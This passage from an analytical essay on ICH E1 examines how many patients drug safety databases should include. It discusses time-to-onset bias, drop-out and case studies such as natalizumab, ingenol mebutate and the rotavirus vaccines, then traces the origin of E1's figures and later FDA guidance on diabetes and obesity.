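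Such analyses often fit a Weibull curve, a standard formula for waiting times, in which the risk at time t is proportional to t^(β − 1). The risk falls with time if β is below 1, stays constant if β is 1, and rises if β is above 1. For adalimumab, β was 0.42, so the risk after a year would be about a quarter of the risk after a month.

That reading is unreliable, because the reports cover only people who had an event and do not show how many others were still taking the drug. Suppose a drug's risk never changes, but every three months half of the remaining users stop taking it. Half of the cases will then occur in the first three months and three-quarters in the first six, because that is when most people are taking it. *Sex- and age-stratified pharmacovigilance of methotrexate-associated adverse events in pediatric leukemia* found 72% of events in the first 30 days and warns against interpreting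 this as a falling risk.

People are also less likely to suspect a drug after they have stopped taking it. *The Impact of Duration of Treatment on Reported Time-to-Onset* (Karimi, Star and colleagues, 2013) used the World Health Organization's database of reports to compare six drugs usually taken for three weeks or less with six taken for three months or more. All twelve can cause both angioedema (sudden swelling under the skin) and hepatitis (inflammation of the liver). The typical time to hepatitis was 7.5 days for the short-term drugs and 28 days for the long-term ones. For angioedema, it was half a day and 8 days. Angioedema, though a sudden reaction, therefore appeared to take slightly longer with the long-term drugs than hepatitis, a slow one, took with the short-term drugs.

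An earlier prospective study found that liver injury from drugs took a median of 42 days to develop, which suggests that the reports make hepatitis seem to start sooner than it does. One weakness of the comparison is that four of the six short-term drugs were antimicrobials, and Karimi and colleagues could not rule out that infections caused some of the hepatitis.

Trials give better evidence, because researchers know how many people are still taking part. *A phase III, 52‐week, open‐label study to evaluate the safety and efficacy* of sofpironium, a gel for excessive sweating, reports the share of patients with an adverse event in each three-month period. The share fell from 54% in the first period to 16%, 10% and 3.5% in the next three. These figures support E1's premise less strongly than they may appear to, because the researchers evidently counted each patient once, at the first event,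 and left those patients in the denominator afterwards. The counts for the separate periods add up exactly to the number of patients who had any event.

Of the 235 patients, 126 had an event in the first period, so at most 109 could have a first event in the second period. Of these, 29 did, which is at least 27% rather than the published 16%. The figures for the third and fourth periods are at least 21% and 10%. The risk of a first event did fall, but much more slowly than the published percentages suggest. All three serious events occurred after the first three months. Three events are too few to establish a pattern, but they illustrate the main limit of the premise. It concerns the number of events and not their severity, so it can hold even if the most serious events come late.

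On this evidence, the premise describes common events fairly well but is a poor guide to any particular serious one. A company can also check it for its own drug, which is one purpose of the six-month cohort. Suppose an event affects 5% of patients in the first three months and 2.5% in the next three. Among 300 patients, about 15 would have the event in the first period and 7 or 8 in the second, a difference that chance could easily produce. Among 600, the expected counts are 30 and 15, and the difference would be statistically significant more often than not. The upper end of ICH's range is therefore much more useful for checking the premise. If an event affects only 1% of patients in three months, even 600 patients would be too few to reveal a trend.

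The larger number also raises the chance of seeing at least one case of a delayed event, from 78% to 95% if the event affects 0.5% of patients by the sixth month.

### Allowing for drop-out

Patients leave long trials because they feel better, feel worse, move away or tire of the visits. A company therefore has to enrol more than 100 people to fill the one-year cohort:

Number to enrol = number needed ÷ (1 − drop-out rate)

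If 30% of patients drop out over the year, 143 must start for 100 to finish (100 ÷ 0.7 = 142.9). If they leave at a steady rate, about 16% will have gone by the sixth month. The company must therefore start about 360 people to have 300 left then, or about 720 to have 600.

A 30% loss is realistic. In the sofpironium data, the number of patients under observation fell 31% over the year, from 235 to 163, although only eight stopped because of an adverse event.

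Even if the company has predicted the drop-out rate correctly, 100 is only the average number of people who would finish out of 143 enrolled, and there is a 46% chance that fewer than 100 will. The company would need to enroll about 156 people to have a 95% chance of at least 100 finishing.

Drop-out can also hide a harm. Suppose a drug injures the livers of 10 of the 143 people who start it, and eight of the ten feel ill and stop taking it. Among the 100 people who finish the year, only two have liver injuries, a rate of 2%, but the drug has harmed 7% of those who took it. Enrolling more people doesn't correct this error, because the same proportion will leave early. The company has to count events among everyone who started the drug and keep in touch with people after they stop taking it.

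### Natalizumab

Natalizumab (Tysabri) is an antibody infusion that reduces relapses in multiple sclerosis. FDA approved it in November 2004. In February 2005 its manufacturers, Biogen Idec and Elan, withdrew it from sale and from trials because two patients with multiple sclerosis had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that often kills. The JC virus, which causes PML, infects most people in childhood and normally does no harm. PML almost always occurs in people with weakened immune systems, and doctors had not previously associated it with multiple sclerosis. Its background rate in patients with multiple sclerosis was therefore close to zero, so two cases were enough to cause concern. Doctors also diagnosed PML in a patient who had taken natalizumab for Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel.

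Yousry, Major and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluation of patients treated with natalizumab for progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy*, looked for further cases by examining 3,116 of the 3,417 people who had taken the drug in trials. Each gave a detailed medical history and had a physical examination and a brain scan, according to NIH's *Evaluation of Patients Treated With Natalizumab Finds No New Cases* (2006). A panel of specialists reviewed 44 suspected cases and confirmed none. That left the three known cases, or about 1 in 1,000 people treated for an average of 17.9 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000.

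This was twice E1's total, with an average exposure well beyond a year, but it still left open the most important question, whether the rate would climb with longer treatment. Slides on the National Academies website include this question and describe the rate as a "major uncertainty". Nobody knew the answer in 2006, because few patients had taken the drug for much longer than two years.

Some people also hoped that natalizumab was dangerous only in combination with other drugs. According to slides by Hughes, the two patients with multiple sclerosis had also been taking interferon beta, and the patient with Crohn's disease had recently taken an immunosuppressant. Natalizumab returned to the American market in June 2006, and in 2008 FDA reported two new cases in patients who had been taking it alone for 14 and 17 months.

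A monitoring programme called TOUCH recorded how many patients were taking natalizumab and for how long, as well as the cases of PML. Its data could therefore be used to calculate incidence, unlike ordinary reports, which don't show how many patients took the drug. Using data up to January 2011, FDA put the incidence at 0.3 per 1,000 patients for up to 24 infusions, 1.5 per 1,000 for infusions 25 to 36, and 0.9 per 1,000 for infusions 37 to 48. Patients have the infusions about once a month, so the rate in the third year was five times the rate for the first two years combined. The lower figure for the fourth year may reflect a real decline or chance.

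E1's cohorts were unlikely to reveal this. At 0.3 per 1,000, the chance of at least one case among 100 people is 3%, even if all of them continue for two years. If all 1,500 people in E1's total were treated for that long, the chance would be 36%. A 95% chance would require treating about 10,000 people for two years, with about three cases expected in 20,000 patient-years. Because the risk rises with time, treating only 2,000 people for three years would be expected to produce between three and four cases in 6,000 patient-years.

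Later data confirmed that the trials had shown only part of the risk. By February 2012 there were 212 cases of PML among 99,571 patients, or 2.1 per 1,000, according to *Risk of natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy*. *Natalizumab-Related Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy in Multiple Sclerosis* (Prosperini, de Rossi and colleagues, 2016) describes 39 Italian patients who developed PML after an average of 39 infusions, or more than three years of treatment.

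The risk also varies greatly between patients. *Monoclonal Antibodies in the Treatment of Relapsing Multiple Sclerosis* puts it at 0.07 per 1,000 for people whose blood contains no antibodies to the JC virus. For people with antibodies, it is 17 per 1,000 over six years, or 27 per 1,000 if they have previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system.

Companies can recruit large long-term cohorts. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) found some with more than 1,000 people treated for a year. But that doesn't mean FDA should have required three-year trials before approving natalizumab, because three years is a long time to withhold an effective drug from people with a disabling disease. At FDA's advisory committee meeting in March 2006, patients who knew the drug could kill them strongly favoured its return.

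### Ingenol mebutate

Ingenol mebutate, sold as Picato, was a gel for actinic keratosis, patches of sun-damaged skin that can turn into skin cancer. Patients applied it once a day for three days on the face or scalp, or for two days elsewhere. The four main trials ended on day 57, according to EMA's *CHMP assessment report*, which supported the drug's approval in 2012. Only patients with unresolved skin reactions or other effects of treatment had further visits.

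There was concern from the beginning that ingenol mebutate gel might itself promote skin cancer. EMA's *Assessment report* (2020) pools nine eight-week trials in which 1,038 people used the gel and 790 used the same gel without the drug. Skin cancers appeared in the treated area in 0.1% of the first group and 0.5% of the second, so these trials showed no sign that the drug increased the risk.

As a condition of approval, EMA had required a three-year trial comparing ingenol mebutate with imiquimod, a cream for the same disease. By the end, 6.3% of the 240 people on ingenol mebutate had skin tumours in the treated area, compared with 2.0% of the 244 on imiquimod. The difference developed between about 3 and 18 months after treatment, when follow-up in the original trials would already have ended.

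Trials of a close chemical relative, ingenol disoxate, show the effect of longer follow-up even more clearly. After eight weeks, 0.7% of patients on the drug and 0.6% on the inactive gel had skin tumours in the treated area. In the four trials that continued to 14 months, the figures were 7.7% and 2.9%, and the two groups began to diverge at about month five. By the formula for comparing two groups, a trial would need about 340 people per group to detect the 14-month difference with 80% power, and about 100,000 per group to detect the eight-week difference.

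Long follow-up can still mislead if the patients followed don't represent everyone who takes the drug. In three other studies of ingenol mebutate, researchers followed only patients whose keratoses had cleared completely, who were probably at lower risk of skin cancer than the rest. They observed 192 of these patients for a year and found no skin cancers. By the rule of three, that puts the risk below about 1.6% for patients like these, but it could be higher for others.

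Reports from ordinary use were misleading about when the skin cancers appeared. Two-thirds of the skin cancers that people reported to the company came within four months of treatment, but in the long-term trials of the two drugs, 34 came within four months and 131 came later. This difference is partly due to the longer period of observation after month four. EMA also points out that people are less likely to connect a tumour with a gel they used many months before, the same bias that Karimi and colleagues described.

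EMA suspended the drug in January 2020, and the European Commission withdrew its authorisation in February at the company's request. In April, EMA's safety committee concluded that the risks outweighed the benefits, although it had no proof that the gel caused cancer. The long-term trials of ingenol mebutate against inactive gel had found no significant difference. Imiquimod might have prevented some tumours, making ingenol mebutate look worse by comparison. In the disoxate trials, the strong skin reactions could have shown doctors who was using the active gel and led them to take more biopsies. The committee decided that these explanations did not account for the excess of tumours. It also considered that the gel worked less well than three alternative treatments, with success in only 43% of patients after a year.

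Detecting this problem required observing patients for longer after they stopped using the gel. Longer treatment would not have exposed it, because nobody was meant to use the gel for more than three days at a time. Ingenol mebutate was a short-term drug and so outside E1's scope, but a company with a long-term drug could make the same mistake while meeting all three of the guideline's figures. E1 specifies how long patients should take a drug, but not how long to follow them after the last dose.

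## Where the numbers came from and how firm they are

Two of E1's three figures trace back to a European guideline, *Clinical Investigation of Medicinal Products for Long-Term Use*, which covers testing drugs that patients will take for months or years. CPMP, the European Community's medicines committee, adopted it in February 1987, more than seven years before ICH finished E1.

### The European guideline of 1987

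The CPMP wrote that a company's data "must generally include" a large and representative group of patients treated for at least 12 months, and gave 100 as an example of a suitable size. In certain cases, a company could justify studying 200 to 300 patients for six months instead. The committee thought this might suit drugs that people take on and off. It gave no calculation for either figure.

| Point | CPMP, 1987 | ICH, 1994 |
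|---|---|---|
| Drugs covered | All long-term drugs, including those for heart failure | Long-term drugs for non-life-threatening conditions |
| One year | About 100 patients | 100 patients |
| Six months | 200 to 300 patients, in certain cases, instead of the one-year group | 300 to 600 patients, who can include the one-year group |
| Total | No figure | About 1,500 people |
| Event rates | "Frequent" serious reactions, with no figure | About 1% over three months, 0.5% to 5% for delayed events, and a 3% limit over a year |
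| When the one-year data are due | Before approval | Before approval in the United States and Japan, but possibly afterwards in the European Union |
| Choice of patients | Representative of future users, including the elderly and children where appropriate | No instruction |
| Monitoring | Symptoms, blood counts and blood chemistry | No instruction |
| Stopping treatment | Look for withdrawal symptoms and rebound effects where appropriate | No instruction |

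The most important change is that ICH asked for both six months and a year of treatment, which CPMP had presented as possible alternatives. Under the 1987 guideline, a company with a hay fever drug might have applied with 200 patients treated for six months and nobody treated for a year. Under E1, it would usually need at least 300 patients treated for six months, with 100 of them continuing for a full year.

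CPMP expected the one-year data to support the application for approval, but under E1, companies in the European Union could supply the data later.

CPMP may have arrived at the lower figure of 200 by counting patient-years, since 200 people treated for six months and 100 treated for a year both amount to 100 patient-years. The guideline does not confirm this. If the committee did use this method, it assumed that risk stays constant throughout the year, which is untrue of many harms.

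ICH seems to have inherited E1's scope as well as the figure of 100. CPMP defined long-term use as at least six months of continuous treatment, or frequent intermittent treatment that adds up to a similar exposure. It took this definition from its own guidelines on testing whether drugs cause cancer. ICH used nearly the same definition but excluded life-threatening diseases.

Several of CPMP's other requests have no equivalent in E1. CPMP would accept a claim that adverse reactions were relatively rare only if comparative studies supported it, whereas ICH only observed that cause is harder to judge without a control group. CPMP also wanted full records of critical events, including those that happened after a patient stopped the drug. Companies that followed this advice would have been more likely to notice a late harm like the skin tumours in the ingenol trials, though CPMP did not specify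 how long they should keep looking.

### What companies were already submitting

The 1987 guideline contains no total, but E1's figure of about 1,500 is very close to what companies were already submitting. In 1991, Rawlins and Jefferys published a study of applications to sell new active substances in the United Kingdom between 1987 and 1989. According to Duijnhoven and colleagues, the study found that a median of 1,480 people had taken the drug in successful applications and 1,052 in unsuccessful ones.

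Successful applications included between 129 and 9,400 people, and unsuccessful ones between 43 and 15,962, so the size of the database did not by itself determine approval.

ICH did not explain its total of about 1,500, but probably took it from existing practice. The closeness of the two numbers suggests this, as does ICH's wording. It wrote that it "anticipated" the total, which sounds more like a forecast of what companies would submit than a calculation of what they should. The figure was also the top of the range that Japan already accepted.

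The match could still be a coincidence. Rawlins and Jefferys looked at new active substances in general, in one country, while E1 covers only long-term drugs for non-life-threatening conditions. ICH also said that tests of effectiveness "may be occasionally larger" than the guideline suggests. If the drafters expected such tests to need more people only occasionally, they may have seen 1,500 as a demand for extra patients rather than a description of ordinary programmes.

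If the total comes from existing practice, it reflects the number of people companies needed to show that their drugs worked. Duijnhoven and colleagues write that the need to establish efficacy mainly, if not entirely, determines the size of a development programme. The number of patients needed to show efficacy has no fixed relationship to the number needed to find harms. A few hundred patients can be enough to show that a drug with a large, easily measured benefit works, but that drug is no less likely to damage the liver than one that needs more patients.

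Successful British applications included a median of 1,480 people, so a strict minimum of 1,500 for every kind of drug would have excluded most of them, though some of those drugs would have been outside E1's scope anyway. This may be why ICH expressed the total as an expectation.

### How ICH agreed on the text

ICH made this subject an early priority and assigned it to its efficacy expert group. The group's draft appeared around the time of ICH's second conference, in Florida, and the steering committee recommended the final text at a meeting in Brussels a year later. More than 200 experts from regulators and companies attended the Brussels meeting to advise the committee, according to The Pharma Letter's *ICH moves into regulatory communications*.

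FDA reported that the agreed text followed "consideration of the comments received and revisions to the guideline", but did not describe the comments or the revisions. The notice therefore does not show whether any of the three figures changed after the draft. Evidence of a change would be in the draft FDA published on 1 March 1994 and the comments in its public docket.

The final text includes regional exceptions on Japan's total and on when the one-year data were due. These suggest what each region would not give up, but we can't tell from them what it originally proposed.

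The 1987 guideline makes Europe's earlier position clearer. Its one-year figure stayed the same in E1, but the six-month figure rose from 200–300 patients to 300–600. Either the European regulators had decided that they needed more patients or another party had persuaded them. Companies had a reason to resist the increase, since they would have to recruit the additional patients and keep them in trials for six months.

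### Which reasons support which numbers

ICH did not apply all three of its grounds (experience, statistics and practicality) to each figure.

| Figure | Experience | Detection statistics | Practicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 to 600 for six months | Most adverse drug events first occur within a few months | A range of rates, 0.5% to 5%, but no calculation | Not mentioned |
| 100 for a year | Concern about late or worsening harms, but little information on timing | A 3% upper limit if no serious event occurs | Mentioned but not explained |
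| About 1,500 in total | No reason given | No reason given | No reason given |

ICH called the choice of 100 patients for the one-year cohort largely a judgement, but said it rested on practical considerations and on the chance of detecting events at a given rate. It also gave the 3% limit that follows from the rule of three. Duijnhoven and colleagues' statement that E1 does not provide the reasons for choosing 300 and 100 is therefore too strong for the one-year cohort.

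However, the figure of 100 probably did not come from the 3% limit. CPMP had already used 100 in 1987 without mentioning 3%, so ICH may have calculated the limit from the existing number. If ICH had started from the limit, it would have had to decide why 3% was low enough. A limit of 1% would have required 300 patients for a year. E1 does not explain why a possible 3% risk of serious harm was acceptable, or which practical considerations ruled out a larger group.

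The reasoning for the six-month cohort is less complete, but one can partly reconstruct it. With 600 patients, a company has a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of an event that affects 0.5% of patients, the lowest rate in ICH's range. With 300, it has the same chance for an event that affects 1%. ICH may have made this calculation, but it did not publish one. The top of the range, 5%, cannot have determined the cohort's size, because 60 patients would be enough for a 95% chance of seeing an event that common.

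For the total of 1,500, E1 contains no reasoning at all. It is possible to invent some. ICH wanted companies to characterise events that affect about 1% of patients over three months. Suppose this meant estimating such a rate to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence. The usual approximate formula for the number of people needed is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected rate and d is the margin of error. With p = 0.01 and d = 0.005, the result is 1,521, close to the guideline's 1,500. This is weak evidence that 1,500 was calculated this way, because anyone who already knows the answer can choose a margin that produces it. A margin of 0.6 percentage points would give 1,056 people, and 0.4 would give 2,377. The calculation also assumes that everyone takes the drug for three months, whereas ICH allowed people with shorter exposure to count.

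The complaint that E1 gives no rationale therefore fits the total best, although Duijnhoven and colleagues direct it at the two smaller figures. They recommend following at least 1,000 to 1,500 patients for the long term, partly because this is comparable to the total E1 already requires, but that total is the only figure in E1 with no stated justification. If no cases occurred among that many patients over a year, the upper limit would fall from 3% to between 0.2% and 0.3%, which would be a real improvement.

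O'Neill's remark that statisticians had paid the draft no attention also casts some doubt on ICH's claim to have considered statistics. It suggests that the figures received little outside statistical scrutiny before ICH adopted them, though the expert group may still have had statistical advice.

In *Drug Trials and Evidence Bases in International Regulatory Context*, Abraham (2007) argues that international standards for drug trials are "not themselves robustly evidence-based". He attributes them largely to the commercial and political interests of drug companies and regulators. E1 is one of the guidelines he cites.

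The history of the figures gives his argument some support. Industry associations helped to sponsor E1, and a total close to existing practice would have cost the average company little. But ICH also raised the six-month figure and made it a general expectation, which would have cost companies money. Commercial influence is a plausible explanation for the total, but the numbers alone don't show whether ICH chose it for that reason or because it sincerely believed existing practice was adequate.

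The drafters may have had evidence, although E1 lists no references. Abraham also cites a 1996 article by Brown, Kaitin and colleagues on the population exposure required to assess safety. Its subtitle is "Report to the ICH working group", so someone had studied the question for ICH. E1 refers only to "available information", so a company or reviewer cannot check from the guideline how good that information was.

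### How much weight the figures can bear

The figure of 100 has been stated more firmly over time, though the only justification added was the 3% limit. It was an example in 1987 and an "acceptable" number in 1994, and by 2013 Duijnhoven and colleagues were describing it as a minimum that E1 required.

Their total differs from E1's in the other direction. They give it as at least 1,000 to 1,500 people, but the final text of E1 has "about 1,500" and does not give 1,000 as a total. If a company relied on the summary and tested a drug in 1,000 people instead of 1,500, its chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 user in 1,000 would fall from 78% to 63%.

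ICH called for more research on timing, which left room for the numbers to change. FDA also invited the public to send new data at any time and promised to review the comments periodically and amend the guideline where appropriate. The three figures still have not changed in more than thirty years.

The statistical assurance changes gradually around E1's numbers. If none of 100 patients treated for a year has a serious event, the upper limit on the rate of such events is 3.0%. With 90 patients it is 3.3%, and with 50 it is 5.8%. The chance of seeing at least one case of a 1-in-1,000 harm is 78% with a total of 1,500 people, 74% with 1,350 and 53% with 750. A reviewer therefore has little reason to reject a database because it is a tenth smaller than E1 suggests, but good reason to question one that is half the size.

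## Deciding when more or fewer patients are needed

The seventh point of E1 lists five circumstances in which its numbers may not apply. Four call for more patients and one allows fewer, but ICH did not say by how much. The change can be very large. After one rotavirus vaccine turned out to harm about 1 infant in 10,000, the makers of the next two each enrolled more than 60,000 infants in a single trial.

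A company planning its trials can check whether each exception applies to its drug, in the order ICH lists them. Different exceptions affect different parts of the plan, such as the length of treatment, the number of people or the need for a control group. The same people can count toward more than one exception. If one exception means treating 3,000 people and another means treating 600 people for two years, the 600 can be part of the 3,000.

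### Is there reason to expect a late harm?

FDA's 1995 notice gives three grounds for expecting adverse drug events that develop late or get worse with time: animal studies, experience with related drugs, and properties of the drug already known to be associated with such events. Buildup in the body over many months might be one such property.

Any of these requires more patients, longer treatment or both. Suppose animal studies suggest a harm that begins only after a year of treatment and affects 1 patient in 200 by the end of the second year. Treating more people for 12 months would not reveal this harm. The company needs about 600 people to complete two years of treatment for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If 30% of those remaining drop out each year, about 1,225 must start.

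Sometimes examining patients more closely is a better way to detect harm than enrolling more of them. Fenfluramine, a weight-loss drug that came off the market in 1997, damaged heart valves. FDA's draft guidance *Obesity and Overweight* (2025) recommends repeated ultrasound scans of the heart for new weight-loss drugs that act directly on the serotonin system, as fenfluramine did. If scans revealed damage in 1 patient in 50 and only 1 in 500 had symptoms, scanning 150 patients would give the same chance of finding a case as monitoring 1,500 for symptoms alone.

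### Must the company measure a specific rare event?

E1 does not normally expect companies to characterise events that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. They have to when a similar drug has caused a serious event, or when an early trial produces a case that could be a warning of one. The number of patients required then depends on how rare the event is.

In August 1998, the FDA licensed RotaShield, Wyeth's vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In the trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 infants in the control groups had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. If the vaccine had no effect, at least five of the six cases would still fall in the larger, vaccinated group about 39% of the time, so the trials could not show whether the vaccine raised the risk. Doctors reported more cases once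 the vaccine was in use, and Wyeth withdrew it in October 1999. The usual estimate is one extra case for every 10,000 vaccinated infants, with most cases occurring within two weeks of the first dose.

Any company with a new rotavirus vaccine then had to show that its vaccine did not carry the same risk. E1 does not cover these vaccines, because they are not long-term treatments, but the same reasoning applies. A database of 1,500 infants would have had only a 14% chance of including even one case caused by a vaccine as harmful as RotaShield.

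*Safety and Efficacy of a Pentavalent Human–Bovine (WC3) Reassortant Rotavirus Vaccine* (Vesikari, Matson and colleagues, 2006) reports the trial of Merck's vaccine, RotaTeq. Healthy infants aged about 6 to 12 weeks received three oral doses of vaccine or placebo, and neither their families nor the researchers knew which. The researchers contacted the families about 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose to ask about serious events. They planned to enrol at least 60,000 infants and continue towards 100,000 if the result was still unclear.

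Merck had to show, with 95% confidence, that the relative risk of intussusception within 42 days of a dose of RotaTeq was no more than 10. This limit was less lax than it sounds, because RotaShield had raised the risk about twentyfold in the two weeks after the first dose.

Six of the 34,035 vaccinated infants and five of the 34,003 on placebo had intussusception within 42 days of a dose. After adjustment for the repeated checks during the trial, the relative risk was 1.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 6.4, so the vaccine passed. The timing was more reassuring than the totals, because none of the six cases in the vaccine group occurred within 42 days of the first dose, when RotaShield had been most dangerous. By the rule of three, that puts the risk in this period below about 1 in 11,000.

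GlaxoSmithKline ran a similar trial of its vaccine, Rotarix, in 63,225 infants. *Safety and Efficacy of an Attenuated Vaccine against Severe Rotavirus Gastroenteritis* (Ruiz-Palacios and colleagues, 2006) reported six cases of intussusception on the vaccine and seven on placebo within 31 days of a dose. The confidence interval still allowed for about two extra cases per 10,000 infants, so even a trial this large could not rule out an excess of 1 in 10,000, the usual estimate for RotaShield, from the overall comparison alone.

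Monitoring in the United States later linked both vaccines to a small increase in intussusception, between 1 extra case in 100,000 infants and 1 in 20,000. Among the 34,000 infants who received RotaTeq in Merck's trial, that would mean 0.3 to 1.7 extra cases, too few for any comparison to detect. The trials were large enough to rule out a risk as high as RotaShield's, but far too small to rule out a much lower one.

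Few companies will need a trial like this before approval. FDA's 2005 guidance describes a cheaper design, the large simple safety study, in which researchers record only a few outcomes, chosen in advance, in many patients. It is usually randomised, though FDA accepts that a study without a control group can sometimes measure how often a very rare event occurs. Most such studies take place after approval. FDA would consider one before approval if earlier trials had produced a serious warning, such as signs of liver damage, that the remaining studies were unlikely to resolve and that could affect its decision.

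### Is the benefit small or uncertain?

Companies may need a larger database if the drug only relieves the symptoms of a less serious condition, if few of the people who take it will benefit, or if nobody knows how large the benefit is. The size of the benefit is often unknown when the trials measured a surrogate endpoint, which is a laboratory result or other indirect sign used in place of the outcome patients care about.

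In 2005, FDA added two related reasons to study more patients. The drug may be for healthy people, as with a preventive vaccine, or there may already be an effective alternative known to be safe. In both cases, people lose little by waiting for more data. In general, the smaller a drug's benefits, the less uncertainty the agency will accept about its risks.

E1 does not say how to calculate the number of patients needed when a drug's benefit is small. One way is to compare the benefit with the highest rate of a serious ADE that the database could not rule out. Suppose a preventive drug spares 1 person in 200 (0.5%) a heart attack over a year. If none of the 100 people in E1's one-year cohort has a particular serious ADE, its true rate could still be 3%, six times the benefit. If there were no cases among 600 people, the rate could be as high as 0.5%, equal to the benefit, and with 3,000 people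 the upper limit falls to 0.1%. The company and the regulator would still have to agree on how serious the ADE is compared with a heart attack.

Some people who take a preventive drug would never have developed the disease, and doctors presumably cannot tell which. These people face the drug's risks with no chance of benefiting, and a larger database does not solve that problem. In a February 2008 draft guidance on diabetes drugs, FDA said it would generally accept fewer risks in drugs to prevent type 1 diabetes than in drugs to preserve insulin production in people who already had it.

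### Could the drug add to a common illness or cause of death?

If patients already have a high rate of an adverse event, such as heart attacks, a company needs a control group and enough patients to detect a prespecified increase. FDA has applied this reasoning to diabetes and obesity, and now recommends far more long-term data for both than E1 does.

| Document | Total on the drug | Six months | One year | Longer |
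|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICH E1, 1994 | About 1,500 | 300 to 600 | 100 | No figure |
| FDA premarketing guidance, 2005 | 1,500, all from repeated-dose studies | 300 to 600 | 100 | No figure |
| FDA diabetes draft, February 2008 (withdrawn) | 2,500 in phase 3 | No figure | 1,300 to 1,500 | 300 to 500 for 18 months |
| FDA diabetes draft, 2020 | 4,000 patient-years in phase 3; no headcount | No figure | 1,500 | 500 for two years |
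| FDA obesity draft, 2025 | 3,000 | No figure | 3,000, plus at least 1,500 on placebo | No figure |

The 2005 guidance is final. In it, FDA said it was not suggesting that a larger database than E1's "should be the norm". FDA's website still listed the 2020 diabetes and 2025 obesity texts as drafts in mid-2026. A company can propose something different, but it would be unwise to plan a programme for either disease around E1's figures without first asking the agency.

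#### Diabetes

In February 2008, FDA justified the higher numbers by citing the large and growing number of people with type 2 diabetes and the increasing complexity of their treatment. Many patients take several drugs at once, so FDA wanted most of the exposure to come from trials in which the new drug was taken with other diabetes medicines. It also noted that it approved these drugs based on HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. HbA1c is a surrogate endpoint, so E1's exception for uncertain benefits also applied.

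In December 2008, the year after the analysis that linked rosiglitazone to heart attacks, FDA added a separate test for cardiovascular risk. A company had to rule out an 80% increase in events such as heart attacks before approval, and it could combine several trials to do so, according to Pink Sheet (2008). If it could also rule out a 30% increase, it might not need another trial after approval.

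A limit of this kind determines how many events are needed, rather than how many patients. If a drug has no effect on the heart, a company needs about 91 events across two groups of equal size for an 80% chance of ruling out an 80% increase in risk. At a rate of 2% a year, that takes about 4,500 patient-years. Ruling out a 30% increase takes about 456 events, or 23,000 patient-years. Companies could reduce the patient-years needed by enrolling patients at higher risk, who have more events.

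According to FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), none of the completed cardiovascular trials had found the feared increase in the risk of ischaemic events, which are caused by blocked blood flow, and some had found a reduction. FDA withdrew both 2008 documents. Its advisers had told it to base studies after approval on warning signs from each drug's own trials rather than ask every company for the same study.

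However, FDA did not return to E1's numbers. The 2020 draft recommends 1,500 patients treated for a year, including 500 treated for two. Those patients supply only 2,000 of the 4,000 patient-years, so the company needs at least 2,000 more, for example from another 2,000 people treated for a year. If the control groups were of similar size and 2% of patients had a cardiovascular event each year, the trials would produce about 160 events. That is more than enough to rule out an 80% increase, so ending the separate test reduces protection less than it might seem to.

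FDA's draft also calls for giving the drug to at least 500 patients with moderate to severe chronic kidney disease, 600 with established cardiovascular disease and 600 over 65. One person can count in more than one group, but at least 1,200 people should belong to at least one. E1 sets no comparable minimums. If none of the 600 older patients has a particular event, the upper limit on its rate in that age group is 0.5%. That limit may apply only to short-term use, though, because FDA sets no minimum length of treatment for these groups.

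#### Obesity

FDA says E1's standard does not apply to weight-loss drugs because people with obesity have a significant rate of illness and death. The agency recommends assigning 3,000 people to the drug and at least 1,500 to placebo for a year or more at the maintenance dose, the dose patients stay on after they finish increasing it.

According to FDA, these numbers give 80% power to detect a rise from 3% to 4.5% in the rate of an event. That figure is correct for a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase. With the more usual two-sided test, the power is about 73%, and halving the size of each group would lower this to about 45%. For an event that normally affects 1% of patients, a trial with FDA's full numbers could reliably detect only a doubling of the rate.

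Duijnhoven and colleagues observed that trial size in most programmes depends mainly on the need to prove that the drug works. For weight-loss drugs, FDA acknowledges that showing effectiveness generally takes fewer people than assessing safety, and tells companies to enlarge their main trials or add others so that enough people are studied to assess safety.

Companies objected to a fixed number. RAPS's *Industry supports FDA's draft guidance* reports that the trade association PhRMA wanted a more flexible, risk-based approach that would let companies use their own earlier data and include the period when patients are adjusting their dose. Novo Nordisk, which makes weight-loss drugs, also asked for flexibility. The National Center for Health Research's *Public Comment Regarding FDA Draft Guidance for Industry* supported requiring 3,000 patients.

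PhRMA's suggestion about dose adjustment is reasonable for harms that begin early, since many patients will have them before they reach the maintenance dose. It is much weaker for harms that depend on a high dose or long treatment. Someone who spends five months reaching the full dose and seven months on it has taken the drug for a year, but provides little evidence about a year at that dose.

In both drafts, FDA gives another reason to study more patients, which is that a very large number of people will take the drug. ICH did not include this reason in E1, although it allowed fewer patients when few people have the disease. FDA's reason is a good one, because an undetected harm that affects 1 user in 2,000 would injure 50 people if 100,000 took the drug and 5,000 if ten million did.

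### Is the patient population small?

E1's last exception is that "a smaller number of patients may be acceptable" in some cases, such as when few people have the disease. The guideline sets no minimum for these cases. If only 2,000 people in a country have a disease, a company would have to enrol three-quarters of them to reach E1's total of 1,500, and many would be too ill, live too far away or not want to take part.

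The number of people at risk is also smaller. A harm that affects 1% of users would injure 20 people if all 2,000 took the drug, compared with 20,000 if two million did. But each patient with the rare disease still faces a 1% risk, and doctors will know less about it. A small database is therefore easier to defend if the drug offers these patients something that existing treatments don't.

FDA's 2005 guidance separately accepts less certainty about risk when a drug has a unique and important benefit. Safety databases are also usually smaller for life-threatening diseases, especially those with no satisfactory treatment. E1 does not cover these diseases, however common they are. Planners should treat rarity and severity as separate reasons for a smaller database. A company with a drug for a rare but mild skin condition can argue that patients are hard to find, but not that they urgently need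 treatment.

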